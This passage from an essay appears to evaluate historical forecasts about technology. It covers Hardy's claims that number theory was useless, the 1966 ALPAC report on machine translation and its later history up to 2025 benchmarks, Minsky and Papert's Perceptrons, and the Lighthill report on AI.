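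Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key encryption first. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle, and Clifford Cocks devised what is essentially RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method for agreeing on a key. Their method does not depend on factoring. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman announced RSA in 1977.

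So a spy agency had a use for number theory 33 years after Hardy wrote, and the theorems came from Fermat and Euler, two of his own examples of real mathematicians. There may have been earlier uses. According to Cain, Norman Levinson showed in 1970 that codes for correcting errors in transmitted data draw on finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements) and on a theorem about primes that Hardy had thought beautiful. Armed forces need reliable data too. But the theory of these codes began to develop only after Hardy died in December 1947, and public-key encryption could not be used until there were electronic computers, because nobody can raise a 600-digit number to a large power by hand.

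Cain thinks Hardy was too optimistic about how far off warlike applications were. That seems too harsh for number theory, Hardy's own field, where his forecast was correct. Thirty-three years is "many years" on any ordinary reading, and even a use in the late 1950s would have been nearly twenty years away.

### Did number theory break Enigma?

Mathematicians broke Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, with methods that did not depend on primes or any deep property of whole numbers. Some accounts credit number theory, which would have refuted Hardy almost at once. The machine's rotors scrambled the alphabet, and mathematicians call such a scrambling a permutation. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski used the theory of permutations to work out how the rotors were wired. He relied on the fact that relabelling the letters does not change the lengths of a permutation's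 cycles, the loops in which, for instance, A goes to F, F to Q and Q back to A. The Germans' plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, therefore left a recognisable pattern intact. Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman later designed machines, called bombes, that tested guesses about the wording of a message and rejected settings that led to contradictions.

But permutations belong to group theory, a part of modern algebra, which Hardy listed among the useless subjects. He also claimed more broadly that real mathematics "has no effects on war", and Rejewski's work had arguably made that false eight years earlier. Hardy might have replied that the theorem was too simple to count as real mathematics. He could not have known about the work anyway, because the Poles had told only their French and British allies. Armies keep their best uses of mathematics secret, so a civilian could not check even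 a claim about its present effects on war.

### The Hardy–Weinberg law

Hardy also wrote that no discovery of his had made, or was likely to make, "the least difference to the amenity of the world". He had forgotten or discounted a letter he sent to the journal Science in 1908, after the geneticist Reginald Punnett brought him a problem about inheritance. Suppose a gene has two variants, with frequencies *p* and *q* that add up to 1. If people mate at random and nothing else disturbs the frequencies, then after one generation a fraction *p*² of the population has two copies of the first variant, *q*² has two copies of the second, and 2*pq* has one of each. These proportions then stay the same.

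Geneticists call this the Hardy–Weinberg law, and doctors use it to estimate how many people carry a hidden disease gene. If a disease that requires two copies affects one baby in 10,000, then *q*² = 0.0001 and *q* = 0.01. The fraction of carriers is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about one person in fifty.

Hardy called his point "very simple", and by his own standards it was trivial mathematics. His statement about his discoveries was still wrong, because it made no exception for trivial ones. Cain finds little reason to believe that the law's practical value must have embarrassed Hardy, as a historian of genetics suggested. Hardy had no interest in genetics and may never have learned how widely known the law became.

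### A defence of himself

Hardy wrote that his defence of mathematics would be "a defence of myself". He thought professors had a duty to exaggerate the importance of their subject a little. But he had reason to play down its influence on war. He was a pacifist and, during the First World War, secretary of the Cambridge branch of the Union of Democratic Control, a group sceptical of the war. Skovsmose reads the *Apology* as a delayed response to that war. Hardy wrote that if real mathematics had no effects on war, a real mathematician "has his conscience clear", and he called this a "comforting" conclusion.

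Comfort seems to have affected what Hardy included in the book. In the January essay he admitted that mathematicians were indirectly responsible for the mathematics of gunnery and aircraft design, because the people who did that work needed mathematical training and real mathematics provided the best kind. He left this admission out of the book's chapter on war. Two friends who read the manuscript, the philosopher C. D. Broad and the novelist C. P. Snow, thought his treatment of science and war too "sentimental". Hardy accepted their criticisms in a closing note but left the chapter unchanged.

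Hardy's motive is a reason to examine his evidence more carefully, but it does not show that he was wrong. His evidence was mainly that nobody had found a warlike use so far, which was much stronger evidence for number theory than for relativity. Laplace's rule of succession roughly shows the difference. If something has not happened in *T* years, and nothing else is known about it, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next *t* years at *t*/(*T* + *t* + 1). Number theory had gone about 300 years since Fermat without a known military use, which gives a 6% chance of one in the next twenty. Relativity had gone only 35 years since Einstein's first paper on it, which gives 36%. These figures ignore everything else that Hardy could have known, including the published work on fission, but "very unlikely" was a fair description for number theory and much too strong for relativity.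 He expressed the same confidence about both in one sentence, perhaps because he needed to believe that both were harmless to have a clear conscience.

Even so, Hardy's motive may explain less than it seems to. Polanyi and Russell had no life's work in relativity to defend, and they could not think of a use for it either, even with five more years of physics to draw on.

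## The ALPAC report on machine translation, 1966

Rutherford and Hardy each gave their forecasts in a few sentences. *Language and Machines* (1966) runs to 124 pages, and the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences spent more than a year hearing witnesses and running experiments for it. Hardy was asking whether anyone would find a military use for fields that seemed to have none. Machine translation had an obvious use, so the committee instead had to decide whether computers could do the work and whether anyone needed them to.

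### The committee and its question

By the early 1960s, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade, mainly in the hope of reading Soviet science. In October 1963 the foundation's director, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice on behalf of all three. The committee, chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964. Its members included the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp and the computer scientist Alan Perlis. Two others, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation. Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, describes both in his retrospective *ALPAC* as disillusioned with the field's progress.

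The committee thought public funding could be justified if the research was good science relevant to an agency's mission, or if it clearly promised early savings or better translations. It decided that the agencies had mostly funded the research for its practical benefits, so it judged the research on those and began with the market for translation.

### No pressing need

The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the committee found no shortage of translators. The employment service in Washington had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government bureau that sent work to specialists who worked from home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. A scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. The committee wrote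 that "there is no emergency in the field of translation" and was puzzled that agencies wanted to mechanise a trade with fewer than 5,000 workers.

One programme, which paid for translations abroad with foreign currency from sales of surplus American crops, faced five times as much demand as it could satisfy. The committee refused to treat this as a shortage because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable".

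### How well people could read the output

For evidence on quality, the committee turned to a 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research. It compared how people read the same Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, the raw output of the Air Force's system, and that output after postediting, which means correction by a human editor. Readers of both machine versions did worse than readers of the human translation, by these amounts:

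| Subject and version | Less accurate | Slower | Lower comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, postedited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, postedited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

These are poor results, but the raw output was still useful. A physicist might have found it good enough for deciding whether a paper deserved a proper translation. In the earth sciences, postediting hardly improved comprehension.

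Carroll ran a second experiment for the committee. Eighteen Harvard students with no Russian and eighteen people who read scientific Russian rated sentences from six translations, three human and three mechanical, without knowing which was which. They used two nine-point scales, one for intelligibility and one for how much the original added to what they had understood from the translation. The students gave even a carefully made, published human translation an average of only 8.3 out of 9 for intelligibility. The raters also timed themselves, and raw machine output took them about twice as long as human translation.

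To show readers the problem, the committee printed passages from a Russian article on space biology as translated by four systems. One system listed several meanings when it could not choose one, so a list of seeds included "onion/bow", because the Russian word *luk* means both. The Air Force's system translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". In another version, guinea pigs became "maritime piglets".

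The committee compared these samples with sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and remarked that the older samples were more readable. Hutchins considers this comparison a major flaw. The 1954 program could handle only a small set of sentences chosen for it, while the later systems were translating unprepared text, and two of the four were still prototypes. The comparison is unfair as a measure of ten years' progress, but the committee also explained that the early results had been "deceptively encouraging" because the text was simple, which is close to Hutchins's point.

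### What it cost

Postedited machine translation cost the Air Force about $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Its own translators cost $40, outside contractors $33, and the Joint Publications Research Service the equivalent of $21.60. The machine process was also slow, because documents waited for editing and assembly. The average document took 109 days, while the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

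Raw output cost only $7.63, so the committee worked out when the saving would cover the readers' lost time. It valued a reader's time at $10 an hour and assumed that 1,000 words took 0.16 hours to read in raw output and 0.08 hours in a human translation. If *N* people read the document, the saving in dollars per 1,000 words is

21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × (0.16 − 0.08) × *N* = 13.97 − 0.80*N*.

Machine translation saves $13.17 when a document has one reader, breaks even between 17 and 18 readers, and loses about $126 with 175. One agency made 175 copies of about 90% of its translations, and the committee concluded that there were not enough documents with a sufficiently small readership to justify a computer centre.

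This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. The committee counted every copy as a reader, although elsewhere it worried about translations that nobody read. It also took the doubled reading time from Carroll's experiment, in which people were rating sentences as well as reading them. Using the 21% slowdown from the other study would lower the cost to about 17 cents per reader and raise the break-even point to more than 80 readers. But the formula leaves out the cost of misunderstandings, which could easily exceed the cost of the extra reading time. By the committee's own figures, machine translation was cheaper for documents with only a few readers, unless errors were expensive.

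### What the committee predicted

The committee defined machine translation as producing useful text without any human translation or editing. It said that nobody had yet done this for general scientific text, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it. The committee added that nobody could rule out sudden, or at least quick, success, but thought this "very unlikely".

The ALPAC report gave no time horizon, and "predictable" is as ambiguous as "foreseeable". "Immediate" and "quickly" are a little clearer, and officials planning research budgets probably had the next five or ten years in mind.

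The committee also printed a more hopeful view from Victor Yngve, who led machine translation research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yngve agreed that machine translation was not yet useful unless a person edited the output. But he was "convinced that we will some day reach the point" where fully automatic translation would be feasible and economical. He said this required basic knowledge that nobody yet had, and that how soon anyone would get it was "anybody's guess". In a 1964 paper he had argued that a machine would have to "understand" a text to translate it adequately.

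Yngve's forecast that machine translation would eventually succeed did not contradict the committee, which doubted only that success would come soon. He gave no date, so his forecast could never have been proved wrong, and he risked less than the committee did.

The committee still thought researchers were wise to continue "in the name of science", but that their motive could not "sensibly be any foreseeable improvement in practical translation". It credited their work with valuable by-products, above all in linguistics. Programs that analysed ordinary sentences had shown linguists that many sentences they thought unambiguous had several possible structures. The committee was therefore forecasting only that the field would miss its target for the time being.

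Pierce suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. He wrote that small experiments had been "seriously deceptive" and that researchers would see the real problems only when they worked with larger grammars, larger dictionaries and more text.

The committee was also keen on computer aids for human translators. At a West German military translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small trial there, translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average than those with it. Hutchins agrees that the committee was right to recommend such aids.

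### What happened to the funding

In a July 1966 letter, Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy committee that had reviewed the report, relayed a fear that people who read the report in isolation might end support for computational linguistics as well. He asked that Pierce's budget be brought to the foundation's attention. The Academy printed his letter at the front of the report.

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. It also persuaded the public and other scientists that the field was hopeless, and James Lighthill relied on it in his 1973 report on artificial intelligence. Hutchins writes that for years an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about". The committee had called quick success very unlikely, but people remembered the report as saying that machine translation did not work.

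Hutchins also warns against exaggerating the report's effect. Projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended before it came out, and Georgetown had received no money after 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. He thinks the committee overstated government spending on the research. Its figure of $20 million over ten years included work on other subjects and on computer equipment, and the true total was perhaps $12 to $13 million.

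His most important criticism is that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies, mostly for translation from Russian into English. It ignored commerce, industry, and countries that had to publish in several languages. The committee could fairly have replied that three American agencies had asked what they should fund. But in that case "no pressing need" was true only for those agencies, and readers applied it to machine translation everywhere.

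### From Systran to neural translation

Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, later built a system called Systran. Hutchins believes one of the four samples the committee printed came from Systran's forerunner. In 1970 the Air Force adopted Systran at the division whose earlier system the committee had criticised, and in 1976 the European Commission bought a version for translating between English and French. The Commission's translators edited the output, so this did not meet the committee's definition of machine translation, but it did suggest that machine translation with postediting could be worth paying for, which the committee had doubted.

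Météo, a system from the University of Montreal, came closer to disproving the committee's forecast. From 1977 it translated Canadian weather bulletins from English into French. The bulletins use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, and the program passed any sentence it could not analyse to a human translator. In a footnote, the committee had dismissed excellent translations of simple or selected text as "of no practical and limited theoretical significance". That was a fair comment on the demonstrations of its day, but eleven years later a system limited to such text was in daily use. Météo did not disprove the main forecast, because weather bulletins are not general scientific text.

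All these systems relied on dictionaries and on rules that people had written. In the late 1980s a group at IBM tried a different method, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

*P*(*e*) × *P*(*f* | *e*).

The first term is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, which the program estimated from English text. The second is the probability that a translator would turn *e* into *f*, which it estimated by matching words across more than a million pairs of sentences. A program of this kind can choose between "onion" and "bow" without any information about vegetables. The first term favors "onion" because "wheat, peas, onion" is a more likely sequence of English words than "wheat, peas, bow".

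The main things machine translation had lacked were therefore a large body of translated text that computers could read and computers fast enough to process it. Pierce had asked for larger bodies of text, though he wanted them to test linguists' theories. Yngve was right that fully automatic translation would come, but statistical systems became widely useful without the kind of understanding he had thought necessary.

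In late 1997 the search engine AltaVista put Systran on the web as Babel Fish, a free service that gave anyone a rough, unedited translation of almost any text. Google began offering statistical translation in 2006 and started replacing it with neural translation in 2016. A neural system uses a network trained on sentences paired with their translations. It represents the whole source sentence as numbers and writes the translation one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the source and what it has already written. Its sentences were much more fluent than those of the statistical systems, which mostly joined short phrases together.

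### The position in 2025 and 2026

The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the main public comparison of translation systems. By 2024 its tests were becoming too easy. Slator's *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* reports that human evaluators almost always gave that year's best systems between 90 and 100 points. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers picked harder texts for 2025, collected translations from 60 systems and added human translations. Professional annotators then marked the errors.

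The human translation reached the winning cluster, the top group whose members the ratings could not reliably separate, for only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine did better than the human translator. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was the best system overall. Dranch (2025) notes in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that specialised engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below the large language models on every task.

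A single human translation is a limited standard, since another translator might have done better. The best systems still struggled with unusual input, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages. The contest included no translation into English and no research papers, so it did not repeat the committee's own test. It did include translation from English into Russian, and machines that can do that can probably also turn a Russian biology paper into useful English. WMT (2026) will present its next results in Budapest on 28–29 October 2026.

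### How long the forecast held

The committee's forecast was right over any period its readers are likely to have had in mind. Even twenty years later, no machine could translate general scientific text into useful English without an editor.

How long the forecast held depends on what "useful" means. Millions of people found Babel Fish useful from 1997, 31 years after the report. But the committee had already seen similarly rough output and judged it unsatisfactory. It described the field's practical goal as accurate, readable text, "ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist". By that standard, the forecast held for about fifty years, until 2016, though a strict judge might say it held until the language models of the 2020s.

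The loss of funding may have kept the forecast true for longer, but probably not much longer, because research continued in Canada, Europe and Japan, and nobody there produced general translation that needed no editing in the 1970s or 1980s either. More American money would not have bought the text or the computers that the statistical method needed.

The committee judged the need for translation less well. It measured demand by what agencies paid for human translation, and so missed people who would use a translation only if it cost them almost nothing. In 1966 more than half the cost of raw machine output was for typing the Russian into the computer. By 1997 the text on web pages was already machine-readable, and a translation could be free to the reader. Much of Babel Fish's output was still clumsy, but people used it for pages that no one would have paid a translator to translate. The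 committee had seen this kind of demand in the programme that received five times more requests than it could meet, but decided not to count it.

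## Two verdicts against AI research: Perceptrons, 1969, and the Lighthill report, 1973

ALPAC judged a single application of computers. Two later verdicts, both by able mathematicians, covered wider parts of artificial intelligence (AI) research. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, proved that the simplest neural networks cannot do certain tasks, and guessed that more elaborate ones would not be worth pursuing. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Britain's Science Research Council that the project at the centre of AI was failing. Neither Minsky and Papert nor Lighthill predicted that the whole field would be useless. Lighthill expected substantial progress in parts of it, and he refused to speculate beyond the end of the century.

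### How a perceptron works

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. His Mark I machine had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors connected to 512 "association units", each of which responded to some of the sensors. The association units were connected to eight output units. Each output unit multiplied each incoming signal by an adjustable weight, added the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold.

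Whenever the machine gave a wrong answer, the training procedure adjusted the weights slightly to move its output towards the right answer. A theorem guarantees that this procedure will find weights that give the right answers, if any exist, after a finite number of corrections. The machine is called single-layer because training changes only one layer of weights.

The guarantee is no help when no suitable weights exist. The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Connect two inputs, each either 0 or 1, directly to an output unit with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*. There are four points to get right:

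| Inputs | Total | Should the unit fire? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | No | 0 ≤ *t* |
| (1, 0) | *a* | Yes | *a* > *t* |
| (0, 1) | *b* | Yes | *b* > *t* |
| (1, 1) | *a* + *b* | No | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work. On a graph, the four points are the corners of a square, and the unit can only divide them with a straight line. No straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

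One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. Suppose this unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With weights of 1 on the direct connections, the totals for the four points are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answers. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, shows that researchers in the early 1960s knew hidden units could do this. They did not know how to make a machine find the weights itself.

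### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked what a perceptron can do when each association unit receives input from only a small part of the picture. Without some such restriction the question is trivial, because one association unit that received the whole picture could compute the answer by itself. They did not simply prove that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or, which a perceptron can do easily if one of its association units receives both inputs.

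One of their examples was parity, which is whether the number of lit points is odd. With two points, this is exclusive-or. They proved that to compute parity, at least one association unit must take input from every point on the grid, however large the grid is.

Another was connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert gave a short proof for perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small circle of the image. They drew four long figures that differ only at the ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces. No association unit covers both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever the other end looks like. Each change on its own must lift the total above the threshold. Both together lift it higher still, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected.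 This is exclusive-or again, with the two ends as the inputs.

*Perceptrons* also criticised the learning theorem, which guarantees that the machine will eventually find the right weights if they exist. A machine that tried every possible setting would eventually find them too, so the important question is how long learning takes. For some patterns, the time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the grid.

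Nobody has overturned these proofs, but people disagreed about how much they mattered. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, pointed out that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either, so a model of human perception need not be able to. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the single-layer machine as the finished design, when its supporters regarded it as "a temporary handhold". Bernard Widrow, who had led neural network research at Stanford, told Olazaran that the results were "pretty much irrelevant" because his group had been working on much more complicated networks. The proofs did not answer the main question, which was whether networks with trained hidden layers would do better.

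### The "intuitive judgment" about more layers

Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion on whether extending the perceptron to many layers would be useful. Near the end of *Perceptrons*, in a passage that Olazaran reproduces, they listed the perceptron's attractions, including its learning theorem, and saw no reason to suppose that any of them would carry over to machines with many layers. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and added that somebody might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem for such machines.

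This forecast is tentative and has no probability or time horizon. Some evidence supported it. Widrow's group had spent years trying to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. In his words, they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had also failed, and one of its members, Nils Nilsson, wrote in 1965 that no efficient training procedure was known.

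The difficulty was to work out which weights had caused a mistake. A unit with a threshold is either on or off, so a small change to one of its weights usually makes no difference to the answer, and the trainer cannot tell whether the change was in the right direction. Backpropagation, the method that eventually worked, replaces the on-off switch with a smooth curve, so that every small change in a weight slightly changes the error. To find how a weight leading into a hidden unit affects the error, the program multiplies the weight's effect on the hidden unit, the hidden unit's effect on the output, and the output's effect on the error. By working backwards from the output, it can calculate the effect of every weight in one pass, with a few times the computation needed to run the network. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

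Seppo Linnainmaa published the calculation underlying backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks a few years later. The method became widely known only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed, with exclusive-or among their examples, that hidden units trained this way learn useful features.

Minsky and Papert were partly right about the theorem. Backpropagation can settle on weights that no small change will improve, even though better ones exist, and mathematicians have ruled this out only under special conditions, such as extremely wide layers. But by calling research on multilayer networks "sterile", they also predicted that it would lead nowhere, and by 1986, 17 years later, that prediction had proved wrong. By the late 1990s, banks were using multilayer networks to read millions of cheques a day.

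The larger successes also needed data and computing power that had not been available earlier. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used two graphics processors to train an eight-layer network on 1.2 million labelled photographs. It misidentified about 15% of the test images in an annual contest, against 26% for the runner-up. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that special hardware for such methods would have been prohibitively expensive in the early decades of computing. That is probably true of large networks, but it does not explain why nobody trained small ones in the 1970s, since a network needs only a handful of weights to compute exclusive-or.

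### Did the book end the funding?

A university course page, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, gives the popular account, in which *Perceptrons* "nearly killed" neural network research and the Pentagon's research agency, now DARPA, moved its money elsewhere. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that most of the damage came before the book was published.

Widrow's group left neural networks in the mid-1960s because its training methods had failed and its work on antennas was going well. SRI's project ran out of money at about the same time. Charles Rosen, who led it, recalled that it was getting harder "to do a little more each time". Rosenblatt carried on, with plans for a perceptron called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak, but he could not get the money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, said he knew "for a fact"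 that Rosenblatt was having this trouble well before *Perceptrons* appeared. American science funding had also been growing more slowly since about 1965. The Mansfield Amendment then required the Pentagon to show that the research it paid for was relevant to a military need, and a colleague said that Rosenblatt's money had "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

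Perceptrons had more influence than its publication date suggests. Minsky had been making many of the same arguments at conferences since the late 1950s, and he advised the SRI group, which hired one of his students when it changed direction. He and Papert were also concerned about funding. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers were asking for money to build bigger machines "but they didn't seem to be going anywhere". Papert later admitted to "some hostility" and to a belief that misleading work was wasting research funds. Even so, the book seems to have completed a decline that was already under way, since most of the leading groups had left the field before it was published. Some caution is needed because the interviews took place about twenty years later and the officials had their own decisions to defend.

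In a later article, Olazaran argued that the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules, produced the accepted reading of *Perceptrons* as showing that researchers had to abandon neural networks. Papert did not accept that reading either, and complained that the standard history gave him a part in a fairy tale (Papert, 1988). In his parody, which also appears in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White so that her sister can keep "Lord DARPA's research funds".

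Neural network research had meanwhile produced a practical spin-off. In 1959 Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff invented a rule for adjusting the weights of a single unit. In the 1960s engineers used it in antennas that learn to ignore jamming, and at Bell Laboratories in devices that correct distortion and cancel echoes on telephone lines. Widrow later told Olazaran that even the cheapest modems contained a chip with "effectively one neuron". A 1965 forecast that neural networks would yield nothing of practical value would have been wrong almost at once, even though the networks could not yet do what their inventors wanted.

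### Lighthill's three categories

The SRI group moved into symbolic AI and built a mobile robot called Shakey. Research of that kind was the main target of Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who was best known for his work on fluids and had no background in AI. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications from the field and wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, dated his report July 1972, and called it a "highly personal view". The council published it with replies in 1973.

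Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation**, covered machines that replace people for a specific purpose, such as reading print, translating, or assembling products.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system**, covered models of how brains work, such as simulations of the visual cortex, which researchers could compare with experimental data.
- **B, the bridge**, or "building robots", covered devices that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. Examples included programs that played games and machines that stacked coloured blocks.

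Lighthill thought categories A and C had clear aims and respectable, if disappointing, results. He thought category B could be justified only by what it contributed to the other two, and he judged that it contributed little. With so little connecting A and C, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

John McCarthy, a computer scientist who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford University, argued in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that this scheme left no place for AI's own subject, the structure of information and of problem solving, whoever or whatever does the solving. A chess player, for example, has to look ahead whether it is "made of neurons or transistors". Studying how to look ahead is neither automating a job nor modelling a brain, so under Lighthill's scheme the work would fall in B and then be faulted for not being A or C.

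McCarthy's objection is strong, and Martin Lam, one of Lighthill's later defenders, accepted part of it. Writing from a government official's point of view, Lam admitted in 1990 that the classification had "mapped only too well on to the judgements" (Sparck Jones and Lam, *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*). But the objection does not show that category B was succeeding, even by its own standards.

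McCarthy conceded that many AI papers suffered from "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone got a computer to do something new and announced it without explaining how the program worked or what others could learn from it. He also wrote that mathematicians worked on theories with good theorems but little relevance, and that inventors of general schemes for intelligence had published predictions that failed. In his view, there was too much confusion about what the field had achieved for anyone to have written a good review of it. He rated AI as "only moderately successful" so far, with solid progress that was perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences.

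### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, which he called the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows far faster.

Suppose a program is looking for a ten-step plan and can use any fact it has at each step. With 3 facts there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible plans, and a computer that checks a million a second gets through them in 0.06 seconds. With 30 facts there are about 590 trillion, which would take about 19 years. With 300 facts it would take about 190 billion years. Faster computers hardly help, since one that is a thousand times faster can handle only about twice as many facts in the same time (the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2).

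McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised this problem from the beginning, and Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, called it their "natural enemy". In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Michie showed how knowledge can reduce the search, using the example of DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, the chemical formula alone allowed 11,428,365 structures. The program's rules about chemistry and the data from one instrument reduced these to 22,366, and a measurement from a second instrument left only one.

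His other example was a puzzle of McCarthy's, in which two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Trial and error soon becomes hopeless, especially on a bigger board. But every domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so a solver who notices this can tell without searching that the task is impossible.

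Lighthill answered such examples by agreeing that programs worked when they contained a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject, and he named DENDRAL as a success, but he pointed out that people had supplied the knowledge. He considered this a serious setback for anyone who hoped to build a general intelligence, because people would have to do the same for every new subject. The strength of his argument therefore depended on whether machines could acquire knowledge for themselves on a large scale. In 1972 none could, and Michie conceded that generalising from examples was the least understood ability of all.

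Later methods avoided the combinatorial explosion in ways that Lighthill did not consider. A speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10³⁰ possible ten-word sentences to choose from. But if the probability of each word depends only on the word before it, the program need only store the best sequence ending in each possible word. That takes about a million comparisons per word, or ten million for the sentence. Backpropagation avoids the search by calculating which way to move each weight, so the program does not have to try every combination of weights. In a network with a million weights, that would be impossible even if each weight could take only two values.

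### Scoring Lighthill's claims

Some of Lighthill's claims were descriptions of 1972, and they count as forecasts only because he offered them as a guide to what the council should expect. Taken that way, with his own limit of the end of the century, they did as follows:

| Claim | By 2000 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | Wrong for addresses and cheques | Wrong |
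| Speech recognition works only with a very small vocabulary | Wrong for dictation | Wrong |
| Poor prospects for versatile, commercially valuable machine translation | Mostly right | Wrong |
| Chess masters easily beat the best programs | Wrong from the 1980s, but no forecast given | Wrong |
| No general learning systems with a large knowledge base in the twentieth century | Right | Period over |
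| AI will break up as a field | Partly right | Wrong |
| Substantial progress in parts of A and C | Right | Right |

In the late 1990s the US Postal Service began using machines that could read some handwritten addresses, and banks' cheque readers could read handwritten amounts. Both tasks were easier because they were narrow. An address, for example, has to match a real street and postcode. Ordinary letters and notes were still mostly too hard. Phones can now read much everyday handwriting, though old or untidy documents still cause errors. The cheque readers are evidence against both verdicts, because they also used the kind of multilayer network that Minsky and Papert had expected to be sterile.

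Lighthill wrote that money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and that programs could learn from new speakers only with tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling a dictation program for home computers that, after some practice with the user's voice, recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Conversation was harder to recognise, and around 2000 the best research systems still got about a fifth of the words wrong in recorded telephone calls, and more in some tests. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its system made about as many errors on such calls as professional transcribers did.

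Lighthill accepted ALPAC's conclusion about machine translation and added that programs versatile enough to sell had poor prospects because they would need detailed knowledge of the subject matter. Companies sold translation software before 2000, and people used the free Babel Fish, but neither translated general text reliably. Lighthill's opponent Michie also attributed the failures to the need for such knowledge, and concluded that only programs with a store of knowledge could solve the problem. Statistical translation later worked without the kind of hand-built knowledge both men had in mind.

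**Chess.** The best programs in 1972 played at the level of a good English club player. Lighthill gave no date by which they might improve, and used chess mainly as evidence that the intelligence in such programs came from the people who wrote them. McCarthy had bet £250 that programs would do better by 1978, and lost when the chess master David Levy beat the best program of the day. McCarthy also thought that better searching would not be enough for master-level play, and that programs would need to recognise "chess ideas". But Belle, a machine built for fast searching, earned a US master rating in 1983, and Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by examining some 200 million positions a second, and human experts had helped to write its rules for judging them. That fits Lighthill's account quite well.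 His account stopped being true of the strongest programs in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to play from the rules of the game alone.

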